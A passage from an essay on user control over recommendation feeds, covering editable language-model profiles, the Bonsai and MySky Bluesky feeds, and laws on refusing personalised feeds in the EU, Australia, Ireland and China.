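If Ana reads that she "enjoys horror and celebrity documentaries", she can delete "and celebrity documentaries", and the system repeats the last two steps with the edited text. Writing a profile took 10 to 13 seconds on one high-end processor, but each later set of recommendations took a small fraction of a second.

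Öncel and colleagues tried this with seven collaborative filtering models on three datasets. The table compares the best ordinary model on each dataset with the best model that worked from written profiles. The score is higher when items the person chose appear near the top of a list of 100, and a perfect list scores 1.

| Data | Best ordinary model | Best with written profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
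| Films (MovieLens) | 0.5148 | 0.4964 | −3.6% |
| Clothes (H&M) | 0.2695 | 0.2215 | −17.8% |
| Songs (Million Song Dataset) | 0.4619 | 0.3376 | −26.9% |

Öncel and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest. That is fair for films but not for songs, perhaps because a paragraph about someone's taste in music leaves out much of what distinguishes one song from another. But the score measures how well a system predicts people's past choices. People edit their profiles when they want something different from those choices, so the loss may matter less for them than it appears to.

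The researchers then tested whether editing a profile changed the recommendations. Removing a film genre sharply reduced its presence among the top 20 recommendations. Adding a genre had a strong effect in some cases and a weaker effect in others. Drama was hard to add or remove, probably because about half of the films carry that label.

Telling the system about a dislike was less reliable. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", the standard version did not consistently recommend less horror, because its training profiles listed only what people liked. A version trained on profiles with both likes and dislikes responded properly. Users of the standard version would have no way of knowing that deleting the word "horror" works better than writing that they hate it.

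A language model made all of these edits, one concept at a time. Real people would write messier ones, and the tests don't show whether they would be happier with the results. The system still depends on other people's behaviour. If Ana writes that she loves musicals, her vector moves towards those of people with similar profiles, and the model recommends what such people chose. Because the profile becomes a single vector, she could ask in plain English for slasher films and musicals and still not get both, unless the system adopted something like the several vectors per user that Guo and colleagues proposed.

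### Feeds built from a description

Bonsai, the tool built by El Malki and colleagues at Princeton, goes further and ignores the user's behaviour altogether. It runs on Bluesky, which lets outsiders create feeds for its users. The user first describes what the feed is for. A language model then suggests sources, such as accounts and hashtags, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can change any of these. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits these instructions. Bonsai removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using a balance the user sets.

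Popularity is likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies, so other people's behaviour can still affect the order. But Bonsai doesn't look for people who resemble Ana or use her clicks. If she asks for climate science and then spends ten minutes on a post about a celebrity divorce, her feed stays the same.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in the summer of 2025, for a median of 11 days, and built 36 feeds. The researchers asked seven people to judge 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against each feed's instructions. The judges rated 26% of the posts perfectly relevant, 44% relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% as posts that the instructions should have kept out.

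The 70% is hard to judge without knowing how many posts in Bluesky's ordinary feeds would have met the same instructions. The 7% is more troubling than it looks, because only 15 of the 36 feeds included a request to filter out or reduce something, and the rate in those feeds may well have been higher. Unwanted posts matter far more to someone who asked not to see posts about a war than to someone who is bored by football.

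Several participants were relieved that their behaviour no longer affected their recommendations. One said they could like or reply to a post without worrying about what it would do to their feed. This worry is a drawback of engagement-based systems, which force people to choose between expressing themselves and managing their recommendations. Some participants also came across newspapers and accounts that they would not otherwise have found, so stating their interests did not simply narrow what they saw.

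Others struggled to say what they wanted. One found it hard to describe the sense of humour they wanted their feed to match. Another compared good posts to obscenity, which a judge once said he couldn't define but knew when he saw it. Some wanted to give examples of posts they liked rather than describe them. An engagement-based system uses every click in a similar way, so these participants were asking to choose which of their reactions would count.

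People may also write down what they think they ought to want. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it would be wrong to write this down when others had to live through it. Another felt bad about writing explicit rules for news, though they accepted that their clicks already created an echo chamber. A third wrote a rule that allowed a little liberal bias but no conservative outlets. People can therefore be more or less honest in written instructions than in their clicks, and their instructions can entrench political views, as the re-ranking by Milli and colleagues also suggested.

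Building a feed also takes work. Four participants put in considerable effort and thought it was worth it. Five were satisfied with their first feed and made few changes. The other six found that their first feed didn't meet their expectations, and either stopped using it or built a different one. One of them had asked for posts by people living nearby. Bonsai had no location data, so it couldn't provide these, but it produced a feed anyway without making that clear.

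The test conditions favoured this kind of tool. All but one of the participants were academics, who are used to putting their interests into words, and five already used custom feeds. They also received a $50 gift card. Even so, six of the fifteen were dissatisfied with their first attempt, and the general public would probably find the tool harder to use.

### Choosing how the feed ranks posts

A user who doesn't want to describe her interests can instead choose a different ordering. The oldest option shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. According to company figures cited by El Malki and colleagues, people whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day as of November 2021, and largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in experiments in 2020. This drop in use is why companies don't make chronological feeds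 the default. It isn't proof that users lost anything they valued, since they might have regretted some of that time.

Chronological feeds also have faults. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that the most frequent posters dominate the feed and that users struggle to discover people outside their own network. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* cites a study in which people who switched to a chronological feed became more likely to click on partisan news sources. Removing the predictions does not make a feed neutral, because the accounts someone follows may be partisan.

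MySky offers more choices. DiResta built this Bluesky feed with Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Users adjust it with a panel of sliders, and one set controls where posts come from. In a screenshot, 30% of posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts that those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from whatever is popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Another set controls ranking, with one weight for how likely the user is to engage with a post and another for how constructive the post is.

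Suppose the ranking sliders set the weights for engagement and constructiveness, and a post's final score is the weighted sum of the two. An angry post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7. If both weights are 0.5, the thoughtful post ranks higher, with 0.55 to the angry post's 0.50. If Ana moves the engagement weight to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, the angry post ranks higher, with 0.74 to 0.43. She can change the ranking without describing either post, and she can see how much weight she has shifted from constructiveness to engagement.

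The slider for posts liked by followed accounts gives Ana some say over which people influence her recommendations. In ordinary collaborative filtering, the system picks Ben and Cem, and she never learns their names. With the slider, the peers are people she chose to follow, and she can unfollow them or turn their influence down. The slider comes closer than the other controls to respecting her meta-preferences about who may shape her tastes. It has limits, since people often follow others out of politeness. One Bonsai participant said they would be a bad member of the community if they didn't follow certain fellow academics.

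MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, far more than a research trial of such a tool would normally attract. That shows demand for the feed, but people can use it every day without touching a slider. DiResta and Kramer themselves write that there is "tremendous power in default settings". The slider also lets Ana decide only how much constructiveness counts, while whoever trains the model that scores it decides what "constructive" means.

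### Better defaults or more controls

A control that few people use can't do much for users as a whole. Suppose 2% of users find a setting that halves the unwanted posts in their feeds. Across all users, unwanted posts fall by only 1%. Changing the default to remove 5% of unwanted posts for everyone would do five times as much. The shortage of data from Meta's buttons suggests that people rarely press them, and the people who most need help may also be the least likely to look for it. Trattner accepts that controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

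Some evidence suggests that better defaults are possible. El Malki and colleagues cite an experiment by Jia and others in which ranking antidemocratic posts lower reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Users didn't have to write prompts, and the change didn't make the feed worse to use.

But a default also imposes somebody's judgement on everyone. Most people might be glad to see fewer dieting videos, but a nutritionist who studies them would not. Like group averages, defaults are particularly unlikely to suit people with rare combinations of tastes. These people gain most from an editable profile, so they have more reason than others to put up with the work of editing it.

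Companies may find it easier to offer controls than to change defaults. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, many platforms tie employees' performance measures closely to engagement, so a designer whose new default reduces viewing time could be rated lower. Controls don't have to cause this conflict. Ammon News describes customisation as a way for social media companies to increase engagement, because people see more of what they are likely to watch. A company with that aim has good reason to help Ana ask for more of something, but less reason to make sure that her request for "no more gossip" still works six months later.

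## Legal rights to refuse or change a personalised feed

A law can make a company honour Ana's choices even when that reduces engagement. Recent laws and proposals mostly let people refuse a personalised feed altogether, because a regulator can more easily check whether a company has turned off personalisation than whether a request for "no more gossip" had the right effect. How much this right protects Ana depends on which guesses about her it stops, how long her choice lasts and what she sees instead.

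### Europe's option without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, deals with recommender systems in two articles. As Trattner summarises them, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them directly. Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

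EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting her preferences or interests. This covers a feed built from Ana's own history, but also a system that matches her ratings with Ben's or a demographic filter that goes by her age and sex, since both use her data to predict what she will like. Article 38 therefore lets her refuse both kinds of prediction from similar people, although it doesn't mention them.

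If Ana refuses a personalised feed, she will probably still see some suggestions based on other people. When she opens a slasher film, for example, the company can show her a list headed "People who watched this also watched". It can compile the list from other viewers' records and show it to everyone who opens the film, using no other information about Ana. This mostly avoids the objection that the company presumes what she in particular wants. The list still raises a concern about homogenisation, because panels with similar headings concentrated purchases in Lee and Hosanagar's trial.

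Article 38 also covers only what Ana sees. To make the company delete her record or stop using it to predict what Ben wants, she would need other rights under data protection law.

Article 27 is weaker because a platform can satisfy it with one general explanation for all its users. A statement that the feed reflects "your activity and the activity of similar users" could be true and still not help Farah, who wrongly concluded from her feed that she was behaving like a conservative. She would need to know whether she was shown those posts because of her own clicks or because of her address.

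### Whether a choice has to last

A right to leave the profiled feed is of little use if the app keeps switching users back to it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this in 2025. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but users had to find them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after a restart. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds each time.

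On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to preserve their choice when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. This was a preliminary ruling in urgent proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal, so the ruling did not settle the question for the rest of the EU. But the court's reasoning fits the purpose of Article 38 well, since users have little control over their feed if their choice is lost whenever they reopen the app.

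Even if Ana's choice between two feeds lasts, she can't use it to remove the gossip and keep the musicals, because Article 38 only lets her refuse both predictions together. Trattner also notes that neither article gives users a general right to a full reset.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, although they don't cover Ana, who is 22. They recommend that resets be complete and permanent, and that feedback from young users have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their duties to minors.

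Trattner wants adults to be able to make lasting corrections too, including suspending one inferred interest while keeping the rest. The EU could require this through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that covers unfair personalisation, but the Act was still in preparation in mid-November 2026.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act makes online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harms, and the government promoted it partly as a way to give people control over their feeds. The Prime Minister of Australia's September press release, *My Feed, My Way* (2026), promised that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let those over 16 choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or posts from the accounts they follow.

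The law doesn't create this choice directly. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), let the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", but left the choice of tools to the minister. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the vote gave the minister such powers and that the government was consulting on the detailed rules.

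The minister has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty, so it should take effect around the end of 2027. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The right may not last long, because the opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

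GeekRadar points out that choosing the followed-accounts feed determines whose posts Ana sees, but not their order. If the rules allow it, a platform could still rank her friends' posts by how people like her reacted to similar ones. The angry post about parking could then appear above the holiday photo, just as before. Article 38 would not permit this in a feed that a platform offered as its option without profiling, because the European rule restricts how platforms predict what users want. The Australian plan, as the government has described it, instead restricts which posts the feed can draw from.

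The draft's definitions don't solve this problem, because they would cover both the feed Ana refuses and the one she gets instead. A service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account and then show it to that user. That information includes an inferred cluster or a comparison with Ben, but it also includes the list of accounts Ana follows. The minister's rules will have to distinguish between what she has chosen and what the company has inferred.

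The wider duty may not protect her from a feed that changes her politics. An article published by UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, argues that the draft's focus on harmful content and conduct makes it unlikely to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights, which are central to the Digital Services Act. A feed that gradually made its users more conservative, as X's apparently did, could do so with only lawful posts.

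### Opt-in, opt-out and the off switch

Teach Us Consent, an Australian group founded by Chanel Contos, launched its Fix Our Feeds campaign in 2025 to make recommendation algorithms opt-in, and is now campaigning for the same change in the UK. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 Australians pledged support.

The campaign is mainly about misogynistic and other harmful content, not about predicting what users want from the behaviour of similar people. It commissioned a poll of 1,966 UK adults, in which 90% said they were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. This is evidence that people dislike some of what feeds contain, but many might still want recommendations for themselves.

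The default setting could matter more than the right itself. Suppose 1,000 people join an app and 900 never touch the setting. At least 900 get a profiled feed if personalisation is opt-out, compared with at most 100 if it is opt-in. If the app makes everyone choose before showing the first post, the result depends on what people prefer and how the app words the question.

Teach Us Consent considers the Australian plan consistent with its opt-in approach, while *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a right to opt out. Which description is right depends on what happens to people who dismiss the notification, and the government's press release doesn't cover this. If those people stay on the recommended feed, the law will work as an opt-out for them.

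A bill proposed in Ireland by People Before Profit, a left-wing party, is clearer. According to the *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), a video platform could not use profiling to make recommendations to an adult unless she had opted in and the platform had given her alternatives. The bill would also ban recommender algorithms for users who are under 18 or whose age is unknown. An adult might therefore have to prove her age to get a personalised feed, which would give the platform more information about her.

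Opt-in helps with the problem of meta-preferences, because an app that asks Ana at sign-up whether it may learn from her behaviour gets her answer before its feed has had a chance to influence it. Existing users' answers are less informative, since years of use may be part of why some of them like the feed. But newcomers know less about what they are accepting or refusing, so it would make sense to ask again after a few months.

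Opt-in disadvantages people who would have liked the recommendations but never turn them on. For social media this loss may be small on average, since the Twitter users studied by Milli and colleagues rated personalised posts only slightly higher than chronological ones. It is probably larger for music or films, where people can't rely on friends' posts instead. A law that treats all recommenders alike would not account for this difference. The Australian plan partly avoids this problem because its default-feed choice is for social media.

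*Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026) argues against an off switch. Platforms use many algorithms, including ones that detect spam and remove harmful posts, and a chronological feed still needs rules about what to include. Angus and colleagues think the important question is what a system optimises for and whose interests it serves. Their example is YouTube, which says it spreads out videos that could harm teenagers who watch many of them, such as make-up tutorials. Australian under-16s lost this protection when the country's age limit for social media excluded them from teen accounts.

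The example shows that a recommender can pursue something other than engagement, but the article relies on YouTube's own description and reports no measured benefit to teenagers. Optimising a system for Ana's good also doesn't by itself justify denying her a way out of it. If YouTube's idea of well-being differs from hers, she has as much reason to want a switch as she would with a feed that maximises viewing time.

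The objection is stronger when people are offered only a switch. Angus and colleagues suggest letting people prioritise their favourite accounts, nominate sources they value or control what the ranking aims for. The law could turn out to offer more than a switch, because the Australian draft would have let the minister require such tools. Its examples include control over the kind of content a service recommends.

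ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, argues for going beyond chronological feeds. It favours open social networks that are separate from the systems that rank their posts, which would let Ana change her recommender while staying connected to her friends.

The United States government has the opposite objection. Smalley reports that its embassy was worried about regulators imposing the same design on every platform, for example by making all feeds chronological or requiring people to opt in to recommendations. Making every feed chronological would override the wishes of people who want recommendations, but an opt-in rule would still let them turn recommendations on.

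### China's right to delete labels

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, deal more directly with what a company has inferred about a user. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. Providers must also let users select or delete the labels used to target them. If an app has labelled Ana a gossip fan, she can in principle remove that label and keep the rest of her profile. Europe's Article 38 doesn't give her that right.

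This right suits older systems, which attach readable labels to people, better than newer ones. A newer system may represent Ana as a vector of 256 numbers that places her near other gossip fans but contains no label she could delete. Even if the app has a "gossip" label, deleting it may leave her clicks on record, and the system can infer the same interest from them again. To be effective, the right would have to cover the inference in whatever form the company stores it and stop the company from making it again.

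Large Chinese apps, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, have added settings to turn off personalised recommendations. But in November 2024, almost three years after the rules took effect, regulators opened a campaign against "information cocoons". They told platforms not to push highly similar content at users or force users to choose interest labels. This suggests that the regulators didn't think the user rights had solved the problem.

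The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. A Chinese user may therefore be able to reject a company's guess about her interests, but she can't reject the state's view of what she ought to see. If autonomy means having a say in who shapes her tastes, the rules protect her from the company's influence while strengthening the state's.

### What replaces the profile

| Rule | What the user can refuse | Guesses from similar people | What she gets instead |
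|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Profiling by the largest platforms | Stop if they use her personal data | The platform chooses, for example popular or recent posts |
| Australia, "My Feed, My Way" (planned) | Recommended posts in her default feed | Could continue in the order of posts | Accounts she follows |
| Ireland (proposed) | Profiling on video platforms, which is off unless she opts in | Off by default if they use profiling | Alternatives offered by the platform |
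| China, Article 17 | Personalised recommendations or particular labels | May continue after she deletes a label | The platform chooses |

A badly drafted rule could remove Ana's own history and leave her peer group in place, though none of these rules simply does that. If a law banned only the use of a person's own past behaviour, a company could still recommend whatever was popular among women of Ana's age in her country. Its guesses about what she wanted would no longer respond to her choices.

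A feed of the most popular posts overall is an obvious replacement for a personalised one, and Fix Our Feeds has suggested using such posts for "discover" pages. A popularity feed does not depend on predictions about Ana, but what she sees is still decided by other people's behaviour, now everyone's rather than that of people similar to her. It could also increase conformity. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model of Netflix, a popularity chart concentrated viewing far more than the personalised system did.

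A popularity feed can also create a feedback loop without any profiles. Suppose 600 users prefer gossip and 400 prefer football, and people click on half of the posts they see on their preferred subject and a tenth of those on the other. If the app starts by showing everyone one gossip post, it gets 300 + 40 = 340 clicks. Football gets none because nobody saw any, so a ranking based on clicks puts gossip first again the next day. Showing everyone a football post instead would have got 200 + 60 = 260 clicks, which is fewer than gossip but far more than the zero the company recorded.

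Hiding like counts would remove the visible cue that other people approve of a post, but it wouldn't stop this loop. Mixing in some randomly chosen posts would help, because the app would then collect evidence that many people want football. This doesn't need profiling either, so a law could require it in feeds that rank by popularity.

Recency avoids the loop but favours people who post often. Followed accounts reflect Ana's choices better than either, although she may have found some of them through the feed she is now refusing. They also can't fill the screen of a newcomer who follows nobody. If the app suggests accounts based on the newcomer's age and country, it is again guessing from the behaviour of similar people, before they have chosen anything. A right to refuse profiling would therefore need to cover suggestions of whom to follow as well as the feed itself.
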